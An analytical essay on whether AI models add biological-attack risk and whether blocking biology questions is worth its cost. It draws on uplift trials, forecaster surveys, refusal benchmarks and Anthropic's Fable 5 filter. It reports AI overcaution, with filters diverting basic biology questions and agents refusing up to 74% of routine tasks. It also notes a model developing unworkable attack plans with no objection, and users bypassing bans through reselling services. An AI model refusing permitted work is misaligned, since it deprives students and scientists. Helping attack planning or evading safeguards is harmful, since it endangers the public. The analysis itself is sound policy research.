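Righetti's estimates are also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% a year for the AI scenario. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. That is reasonably close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers saw Righetti's figures first and may have stayed near them.

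The share of people who would try is especially hard to estimate. An estimate based on past attempts to obtain biological agents is about 0.01 per million science graduates per year. One based on the rate of attempts to assassinate US presidents is about 0.1 per million, assuming epidemic terrorism is about as common. For biology PhDs, Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 per million. Public records miss plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. They contain only about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year set out to use it. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in the share who try produces a tenfold error in the estimated risk.

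The number of attacks also depends on how long people persist. Of the people who put a month of work into such a project, Righetti estimates that about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. Forecasters expected most successes among unaided graduates to come from people who worked for at least a year. To add many attacks, a model would have to let ordinary people succeed within three to six months, because few would continue for longer.

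### Novices or experts?

The simplest reason to worry about novices is their number. Righetti counts more than 100 other science and engineering graduates for every biology PhD with laboratory training. A novice with a good model might also be able to work alone instead of recruiting specialists, any of whom could refuse or go to the police.

Another argument is that scientific training acts as a filter. Qualifying takes years of patience and reliability, and people who do it usually have a career to lose and colleagues who might notice something wrong. If a model could provide the expertise of a doctorate in weeks, that filter would disappear. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the related point that people with a motive for mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning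 that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

In a passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become feasible. But he sees a serious risk of a major attack when small chances add up across millions of people and several years.

Contrary to the filter argument, Righetti assumes that a biology PhD is ten times as likely to try as another science graduate, because experts know the option exists and have a better chance of success. The main suspect in the 2001 US anthrax attacks, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. If biology PhDs were only as likely to try as other science graduates, their estimated share of today's risk would fall from about three-quarters to less than a quarter. Whether experts or novices are the greater danger now therefore depends on how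 likely each group is to try, which nobody has measured.

One argument for watching experts first is that models will probably help them sooner, because they know what to ask, can recognise many wrong answers and often have a laboratory. A model good enough to take a beginner through a whole project will probably have been useful for some time to people with half the necessary skills. A government that waited for a trial to show clear uplift among novices would therefore respond late.

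The anthrax attacks and Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme can't show whether novices would stay away from such work if it became easier. Both involved trained scientists, but they happened when only trained people had much chance of success.

### Trials with experts

OpenAI's 2024 study found larger gains for biologists with PhDs than for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic has since run a trial with a much stronger model, described in the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview (2026).

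The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders marked each protocol out of 96 and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

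People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group, averaging 0.64 of the available marks compared with 0.37, according to accounts of the trial's chart. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card, gives 0.27 for a control group, which may be the one from an earlier trial that also appears in the chart. The improvement was large by either figure, but the comparison group had only six people.

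None of the protocols would have worked. Those written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and the best had two. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The company also says that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

The model also wrote five protocols by itself, with an average of 4.0 critical failures. The biologists' training therefore added little or nothing to the average written result. This weakens the argument that experts will benefit much more from models than novices will, at least for written work, because a novice might be able to get a similar protocol by asking for one. The novice would be less able than a biologist to find the remaining errors, and much less able to do the laboratory work.

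In a separate exercise with no comparison group, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders did not consider any plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that when a participant proposed an unworkable idea, the model sometimes developed it in detail instead of objecting. People with the relevant expertise can reject such ideas themselves, and Anthropic says specialists consistently produced largely feasible scenarios.

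Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to test the model as an assistant. The median specialist rated its help at two out of four, meaning it saved meaningful time. Several thought it was most helpful in the subjects the user knew least about. One cautioned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field, which would make the model's help look better than it was.

Later models are probably more useful. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic's assessments therefore concentrate on experts. It treats the models this way as a precaution,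 and no published laboratory trial demonstrates such help. No one appears to have published a large hands-on trial with experts either, or with people who have some training but lack a particular skill.

### Scientists in Anthropic's records

The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved working scientists. The company withheld their names and countries, and it does not claim that any of them intended harm.

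| Case | What the scientists were doing | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virologists used a reselling service to seek help with a grant application for altering a mosquito-borne virus at a military institute | Filters blocked the original request; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| 2 | A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, from older, weaker models |
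| 3 | A customer of another reselling service sought a grant for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox | A complete draft application in about an hour |
| 4 | A researcher catalogued venom molecules and designed new ones, with painkillers among the goals | Help building the catalogue and the design software |
| 5 | A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, mostly for stated medical purposes | Research help and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

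All five cases involved attempts to get around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. This is evidence that the users hid who they were, but a scientist in a banned country might do the same to get help with ordinary work. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is stronger than the evidence supports. Anthropic described research that could support a weapons programme, but did not claim that anyone was building a weapon. Its filters also let through most of the work in the last three cases, because they were designed to keep known weapons away from novices. Anthropic banned the accounts in those cases for other reasons.

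Even a complete record of the conversations might not reveal the purpose of the work. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could describe the work honestly while contributing to a weapon.

The cases show that trained scientists want these models enough to evade restrictions, but not that novices are uninterested. Anthropic chose the most notable examples, which probably wouldn't include a novice who openly asked for a weapon and was refused.

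Intent is much clearer in Anthropic's conventional-weapons cases. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets, and test-fired one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic says the people in its weapons-development cases already had hardware expertise. These people resemble the partly skilled attackers who worry the expert side of the debate, because they used the model to fill a gap in a project already under way.

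### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Two bombings in the United States in 2025 are the best-known cases of attackers asking a chatbot for help. On 1 January, a serving special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers contained information already available online and that the model had warned him against illegal activity.

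In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying him with materials, which a chatbot cannot do.

Neither case shows that the chatbot made a difference. To establish uplift, investigators would need to know what each man could have done with a search engine, and people carried out bombings for more than a century before language models existed. The soldier also had military training. The cases support part of premise 3, since people who intend serious violence will ask a chatbot for help, but they give little support to the claim that lack of ability was holding these men back.

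Both men chose explosives over biological weapons. That may be because explosives are easier, in which case better help with biology could change some attackers' minds. Or it may be because most violent people don't want to start an epidemic. Most terrorist groups have supporters to protect and prefer weapons that don't spread. Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. The Palm Springs bomber, however, opposed human reproduction, and Righetti lists such anti-natalist views among the few ideologies that might motivate an attack on everyone.

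### The sceptics' case

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that much of the concern rested on speculation, amplified by prominent figures in the media. Before anyone concluded that AI raises biological risk, they wanted a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of who would cause the harm and how, and a sound way to test it.

Since Zhang and colleagues' trial, the sceptics have been out of date on what chatbots can explain, but their complaint about threat models has held up better. Righetti's model sets out each step, but the evidence on several steps, including motive, is weak, and experts disagree about them.

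Sceptics also point out that knowledge is only one of the obstacles. In a database of attempts by non-state groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Righetti found 48 attempts by individuals to get biological agents, of which 10 succeeded. Obtaining an agent does not ensure a successful attack. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to spray botulinum toxin failed.

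These obstacles make attacks rare, but they don't cancel out uplift. Suppose they stop 95% of the people who can do the laboratory work. If a model doubles the number who can do that work, and the obstacles still stop 95% of them, the number of successful attacks also doubles, though from a very low level. The sceptics' argument is therefore a better reason to think that the absolute risk is small than to think that AI makes no difference to it.

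A more fundamental objection is that few people have a motive. David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted by Transformer, says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and he answers that most people don't want to commit it. Many forms of mass violence require little skill and are still rare, which suggests that lack of ability is not what restrains most people. But a single attack could start an epidemic, so even a very low rate of motivation does not rule out the danger.

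### What forecasters expect

With so few attacks to study, researchers have turned to surveys of expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, as well as 22 forecasters with strong records, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The specialists' median answers were:

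| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The answers are hard to reconcile. A model that lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus would change the world far more than a model that gets a high test score, yet the specialists estimated a slightly lower risk for it. Perhaps they took the test score as a sign of many other abilities. They may also have found such small probabilities hard to compare.

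Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. Based on the specialists' answers, that should have raised the estimated risk to about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, before the results of the novice laboratory trial were known, their median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups differed somewhat, and the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the comparison suggests that people raise their risk estimates more for a hypothetical test result than for a real one.

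The middle half of the answers in that later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters also considered a future version of the trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% without. That fivefold uplift raised their median estimate only from 0.3% to 0.7%. They seem to have expected greater skill to lead to more outbreaks, but less than proportionally. This may be partly because both surveys counted accidents as well as attacks, and uplift for novices would hardly change the chance of an accident at a professional laboratory.

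The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the survey's most encouraging result, but it does not show how much withholding answers alone would achieve. The specialists also assumed that governments required the most advanced models to be closed, that developers protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to check customers and orders. Screening DNA orders would obstruct an attacker regardless of what a chatbot had explained, without requiring models to refuse questions.

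## What open access is worth and what blocking costs

Premise 5 is that withholding answers prevents more harm than it causes, so testing it requires evidence about benefits as well as dangers. Benefits, like risks, are marginal, meaning they depend on what a chatbot adds to what people could do without it. A student's praise for a chatbot doesn't show that it helped, just as a bomber's use of one doesn't, because both might have managed as well without it. If a blocked user can get nearly the same answer from a weaker model or a textbook, that person loses only some time and the difference between the two answers.

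### Do chatbots help people learn?

Education researchers usually report gains in *standard deviations*, which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.3 moves a student from the middle of a group to about the 62nd percentile.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles an uplift study. They gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay about it. One group could use AI tools, and mostly used ChatGPT, while the other had only traditional resources such as Wikipedia. Everyone then took a test without help. The group without AI averaged 56.3%, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the lead had shrunk to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically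 significant (P = 0.068).

Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, and the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations when those who admitted it are excluded. The researchers found no rule-breaking in the second session. How students used ChatGPT also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things kept their advantage, while those who had it write for them lost theirs. But students chose their own approach, and only 9% of the AI users used it solely to do the work for them.

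Other experiments have found that using AI can harm learning. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more maths practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. Contractor and Reyes cite a similar result for software developers, who scored substantially worse on an unaided test after using AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library. But Contractor and Reyes also calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments on AI and learning (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

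A much larger trial let instructors design their own AI tools. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, randomly choosing which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term. Many instructors built coaches that asked students questions before giving answers. In supervised exams without AI, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The waiting classes carried on as before, so some of the gain may have come from the thought instructors put into redesigning their courses. The trial covered mainly applied science and maths subjects.

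A tutor helps much less if pupils ignore it. Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Some year groups practised maths with Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, and others had their usual remedial lessons. Pupils with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what earlier research would predict from the same practice software without AI. The median pupil sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of the days when they practised.

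Adults preparing for an exam may be keener. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people answering questions from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. An equivalence test found that people learned about as much from AI as from expert human tutors, and one AI tutor achieved this at about a 900th of the cost. But *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of the field by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), found little evidence on how long students retain what they learn or whether they can apply it to new problems.

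These studies are evidence that chatbots modestly benefit students who use them to understand something, but not that students need the most advanced model. Contractor and Reyes provided GPT-4o, which was old by 2026, and in Tennessee the benefit was limited by how often pupils asked for help. A student whose biology question goes to a slightly weaker model probably keeps most of the benefit, while one who gets a flat refusal may lose all of it.

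### When the same help serves students and attackers

A model that explains a technique well helps everyone who can use it, so blocking gives up the most benefit where it prevents the most harm. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is therefore evidence about students as well as attackers, and its main result can't be used to argue that chatbots pose little danger while assuming that they greatly improve laboratory training. Anyone alarmed that novices' scores on virology questions rose from 5% to 28% should also count that rise as a benefit to people learning virology.

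Students and attackers can get the same help from a chatbot, but they need different things from it. A student has to know the subject after closing the chatbot, whereas an attacker can keep using it. An unrestricted chatbot that does the work without teaching the user anything is therefore adequate for misuse, even though it is bad for education. This means tutoring studies that test people without AI can understate what the same people could do with it.

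In the laboratory trial, people with models did better on most intermediate steps than people without them. This partial progress is of no direct use to an attacker, but a student can build on it with a teacher's help. A model can therefore be useful in a classroom before it is useful to a lone attacker.

### Patients and scientists

A broad biology filter also catches questions about symptoms and test results. Accurate answers to these questions do not always help the people who ask them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and choose what care to seek. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used other sources of their choice.

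The models in that study dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking patients for missing details. Still, the result is a reason not to use a model's medical test score to measure what patients lose when a company blocks their questions. Anthropic expects its August update to give people more help with lab results and symptoms, and healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Its announcement gives a figure for the fall in diversions but not for any effect on health.

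Scientists have more to lose from a diversion because they often want help at the edge of what models can do. Anthropic says its protein designers worked about ten times faster on parts of drug design with Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which the newer Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. The model also made seven existing biology programs up to 2.5 times faster without changing their results.

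The outside tests are good evidence that the proteins attach to their targets, but weaker evidence about how much faster medicine will advance. Anthropic did not compare scientists with the model to similar scientists without it, and the typical success rate comes from other projects with other targets. Most proteins that attach to a target never become drugs, and researchers elsewhere report that AI helps them less in the laboratory than at the computer. Still, these results are some of the strongest signs of benefit from the newest models, and they come from molecular design, one of the subjects that Anthropic blocks on its public version.

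### The Claude Fable 5 case

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's filters blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched the model in June 2026, Anthropic said it no longer relied on that approach because it was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky research, and because models had become much better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of this class beat specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same ability might help somebody design a dangerous virus.

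Anthropic therefore sent most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It reported that all of Fable 5's filters together, including those for cybersecurity, fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. It is hard to judge the biology filter's accuracy from that rate, which also counts sessions that never mentioned biology. If 2% of sessions concerned biology, the filter could divert every one of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

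The filter was hard to avoid for people who did ask about biology. Silicon Canals reported that journalists at The Verge and Business Insider saw it divert the question "What are mitochondria" and others about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer biology. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said it was triggered almost as soon as new coding sessions began. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

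Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained the classifier on new examples. It kept what it calls a safety margin, still blocking requests that are very probably harmless but that it considers too close to dangerous subjects. By then, diverted questions went to a newer model, Opus 5.

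In August, Anthropic announced an 85% reduction across all biology-related diversions, but its September post on Fable 5.1 applies the figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. On either reading, the improvement mainly helped students, patients and clinicians. Anthropic did not say in either post how many of the remaining diversions affect harmless requests.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits after the August update, and when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it continued to send life-science research and development to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the current version, says that many biology questions still go to less capable models. Outright refusal would hurt researchers more, since Opus can answer many of their questions. But they don't get the new model's distinctive abilities, and switching models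 halfway through a long piece of work can disrupt it.

### Testing what models refuse

Anthropic's figures cover its own product and use its own definition of harmless. Two tests published in July 2026 allow comparisons between companies, but neither included Fable 5.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two sets of tasks written by 14 specialists. The 61 "Routine" tasks came from published research. One example was designing molecules that attach to a snake toxin, which is useful for antivenom. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks were fictional projects that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard, which an agent could recognise only by analysing the biology. The study tested ten models, some in two software set-ups, for a total of 16 combinations. Each combination attempted every task three times.

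The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of Routine tasks, which are legitimate work, and between 1% and 62% of Red-Team tasks, which conceal hazards. Nearly all of them refused Routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more Red-Team tasks also tended to refuse more Routine tasks (a correlation of 0.91), so the stricter ones were no better at telling the two apart. Most refusals came from a company's filter before the model started on the task. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model refused another 4%.

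Part of this result follows from the design of the test. The Routine tasks were full of words that filters screen for, and the specialists wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. The test therefore shows that wording drives many refusals, but not how often filters make mistakes with an ordinary mix of questions. Some of the researchers also work for LatchBio, a company that runs a platform for biological AI agents, which gives them an interest in looser filters. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, one of them describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

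Wintermute and colleagues hoped that models would make better decisions if they could examine the biology before responding. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected about 15–20% of the Red-Team tasks when asked to judge whether each task was safe, compared with 13% when asked only to do the work. The improvement is small, and filters blocked so many attempts that few remained to analyse.

Refusals are especially disruptive for agents, because a block at any stage can ruin the whole job. If a filter wrongly stops 5% of steps at random, it will interrupt about 40% of ten-step projects. Single-question tests don't measure this effect.

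The other test, *BioTIER*, uses 542 single questions, which 15 specialists wrote and sorted by what they thought a model should do:

| Set | Questions | Response to the public | Response to verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer | Answer |

The researchers put each question to 52 models ten times, and a panel of three AI models classified most of the replies as answers or refusals. A reply counted as an answer if it contained what the user had asked for, whether or not it was accurate. On the first two sets combined, the share of questions correctly refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the third set, where the correct response was to answer, most models answered more than 98% of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the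 fewest, 76.3%, and the other strict Claude models also refused more than most models did.

The harmless questions that those models refused were mostly about subjects close to the dangerous ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* interprets these refusals as misjudgements of the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions, which developers could reduce by defining that boundary better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results support this. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate on questions it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless questions hardly changed. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became noticeably more permissive, so a score can go out of date within weeks.

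SecureBio concludes that most public models seldom refuse legitimate science. This is compatible with refusal rates of up to 74% on BioSecBench-Refusal's Routine tasks because the two tests define legitimate science differently. If a virologist with no special access asks a detailed question about engineering viruses, the question belongs in BioTIER's second set, where a refusal earns the model a point. Wintermute and colleagues would probably count a refusal of similar published work against the model. BioTIER is therefore better at showing how models treat students and members of the public, and BioSecBench-Refusal is better at showing how they treat researchers.

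Wintermute and colleagues found that Opus models were the strictest on both sets of tasks. Fable 5 first sent its diverted questions to Opus 4.8, so some researchers could have had a request diverted by Fable 5 and then refused by Opus 4.8.

Neither test measures how much a refusal hinders the user or how much harm it prevents. Reflection AI notes the first limitation in its own BioTIER results. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on prompts that describe the same task but change its biological target, leaves open whether cautious filters prevent meaningful uplift or mainly hinder research.

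### Why a filter for rare misuse mostly catches innocent people

Even an accurate filter will mostly stop harmless people if attackers are rare enough. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology in a month and ten of them want to hurt someone. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 2% of everyone else. These rates are invented, and wrongly blocking only 2% would be a good result compared with the tests above.

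The filter blocks 9.5 attackers on average and about 20,000 innocent people, so only about one blocked person in 2,100 is an attacker. In general:

share of blocked people who are attackers = (b × c) ÷ [(b × c) + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of all users who are attackers, c is the share of attackers the filter catches, and f is the share of innocent people it blocks. Because b is so small, the result depends mainly on f:

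| Innocent people wrongly blocked | Number blocked | Attackers blocked | Attackers among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 9.5 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.3% (an 85% reduction) | 3,000 | 9.5 | about 1 in 320 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | about 1 in 2 |

Reducing wrongful blocks by 85% spares 17,000 people a month, but more than 99% of the people still blocked are innocent. For attackers to make up about half of the people blocked, the filter could wrongly block only one in every 100,000 innocent people.

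Even a filter that always identified the subject of a question correctly would still block some legitimate users. Suppose that 5,000 of the million users are scientists with good reasons to ask about the guarded subjects. The filter would block all 5,000 along with the ten attackers. Anthropic would not call these false positives, because the filter is applying its rules correctly, but the scientists are blocked just as they would be by a mistake.

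The calculation assumes each person asks only once. A company that examines an account's whole history has more to go on, since an attacker would probably need to ask many related questions. A filter can also be worthwhile even if few of the requests it blocks come from attackers. Most people keep a smoke alarm that goes off mainly when they burn toast, because false alarms are a small nuisance compared with the damage a fire could do. Having a biology question blocked is also a small nuisance for some people, but it is a serious problem for others.

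### Who pays

At launch, Fable 5's filter affected anybody who asked about biology. Since August it has mainly affected researchers, and those at strong institutions have more ways around it. Anthropic now offers scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but applicants must lead research at an academic or non-profit institution. They can then add members of their laboratory. Even with these subscriptions, biologists and chemists can use only Opus models.

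Trusted-access schemes are selective too. In September Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations, though it planned to add international partners. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, but gives special access only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. An independent researcher, a student without a supervisor or a small laboratory in a poorer country is unlikely to qualify.

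People in that position may have the most to gain from a good model, because they have fewer colleagues to ask and less money to hire specialists. Anthropic says that speeding up biology software, as Mythos 5.1 did, normally takes a team of engineers weeks and is often too expensive for academic laboratories. Evidence from education weakly supports this. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools where pupils who used a maths tutor over WhatsApp gained about 0.36 standard deviations. The Hechinger Report describes a Taiwanese programming course in which an AI tutor that adjusted the order of problems for each student seemed to help those from less elite schools more. But the Taiwanese students were volunteers, many with highly educated parents, and the struggling pupils in Tennessee mostly didn't use their tutor.

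Blocking questions might eventually do the most harm to patients whose treatments arrive later than they could have. These patients can't complain about a blocked question because they will never know anyone asked it. Nobody has measured this delay, and it could be small if Opus and rival models do the same work nearly as well.

Anthropic argues that these drawbacks are acceptable because a single misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the whole model. The second argument is convincing for programmers, who would otherwise have waited weeks or months longer for Fable 5, but less so for biologists, who would have had to wait for its help with biology either way. The company also points out that filters must be broad to withstand people who disguise their purpose, and that an answer from Opus is far better than none. In June it told Axios that it was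 starting out more conservative and would improve the safeguards over time, and it did so for everyday questions in the August update.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep narrowing their filters, especially when errors affect paying customers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes AI requests says his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of interruptions from its filters. A student on a free account or a scientist in a country the company does not serve has much less influence over which errors it fixes first.

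## Weighing rare catastrophe against everyday benefit

A filter can be unfair to a scientist and still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. Premises 4 and 5 together determine whether it does. Withholding answers is justified when:

share of the added harm it prevents × added harm > cost of withholding

The added harm is the average harm that giving everyone the answers would cause, beyond what would happen anyway. Premise 4 is about the share, and premise 5 is about the whole comparison.

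### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose free access to a model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people. That is 1,000 extra expected deaths a year. If half of the would-be attackers turn to another source when the model refuses them, restricting access prevents 500 of those deaths. If the added chance is a tenth as large, restricting access prevents 50 deaths a year.

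Now suppose the restriction also slows medical research enough to cost 200 lives a year:

| Added yearly chance | Expected deaths added | Deaths prevented | Result after subtracting 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 300 lives saved |
| 0.04% | 400 | 200 | Break-even |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50 | 150 lives lost |

To find the break-even chance of a catastrophe, divide the deaths the policy causes by the deaths it would prevent if a catastrophe were otherwise certain, which gives 200 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 0.04%. The same policy can save hundreds of lives at one probability and cause more deaths than it prevents at another, and no trial measures that probability. Forecasters' estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of hundreds, which is more than enough to change whether the policy saves lives overall.

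Blocking mostly deprives users of time and learning, so comparing that loss with the deaths prevented requires a common unit. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, preventing 500 deaths a year is worth $5 billion, or $5 for each of a billion users. Restriction would then be worthwhile if it cost the average user less than $5 a year, or less than 50 cents at the lower probability. A student who rarely asks about biology might lose less than that, but a virologist could lose thousands of times more.

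### The risk compared with what?

The added harm in the rule is the marginal risk, so its size depends on what the model is compared with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating this risk for open-weight models. An analyst should describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then give evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the remaining uncertainties. They found that six of seven earlier misuse studies had left steps incomplete. The study on biological weapons had not established how large the risk already was or shown that open models increased it.

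Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They acknowledge that their steps don't weigh risks against benefits, so following the steps isn't enough to decide whether to release a model.

Restricting a source of information prevents little harm if people can easily find the same information elsewhere. A microbiology textbook could help an attacker, but there are so many that withdrawing one would prevent almost nothing. Removing a page from search results likewise achieves little if other pages explain the same thing. Trials with novices found that chatbots clearly add something beyond search engines on difficult written questions, but the evidence that they do so for laboratory work is much weaker.

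Marginal risk can also change quickly. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in one area of computer security, the automated discovery of software weaknesses. By July 2026 governments were testing open-weight models on whole attacks. In a joint test by UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release within days, Kimi K3, completed the 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

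A developer that compares each model only with the one before it could end up accepting almost any level of risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, no single increase looks alarming, but the total risk ends up about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The report recommends first deciding how much total risk is tolerable.

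### Open-weight models and the value of delay

The most practical objection to premise 4 is that an attacker refused by a closed model can download an open-weight one. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, using other organisations' data, estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure came from a set of standard tests, and the eight-month figure came from the length of tasks models could complete.

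Newer estimates of open models' lag are similar or slightly shorter. In early 2026, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores on 3 December. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while the best US open model was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

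The lag appears longer in computer security. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and estimated a lag of six to seven months. None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its security results to other fields.

In the invented example, suppose an open model catches up after four months and every attacker can use it. Even a perfect filter would then prevent only a third of one year's added harm, or about 333 expected deaths in total, rather than 500 every year. Keeping the filter after that point would achieve little, but it would also hinder scientists less, because they could switch to the open model too.

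Some attackers would not manage to switch to an open model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and alter. That protects against novices only for a while, because a skilled team can publish an altered version for everyone else. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models and so has an interest in continued open release.

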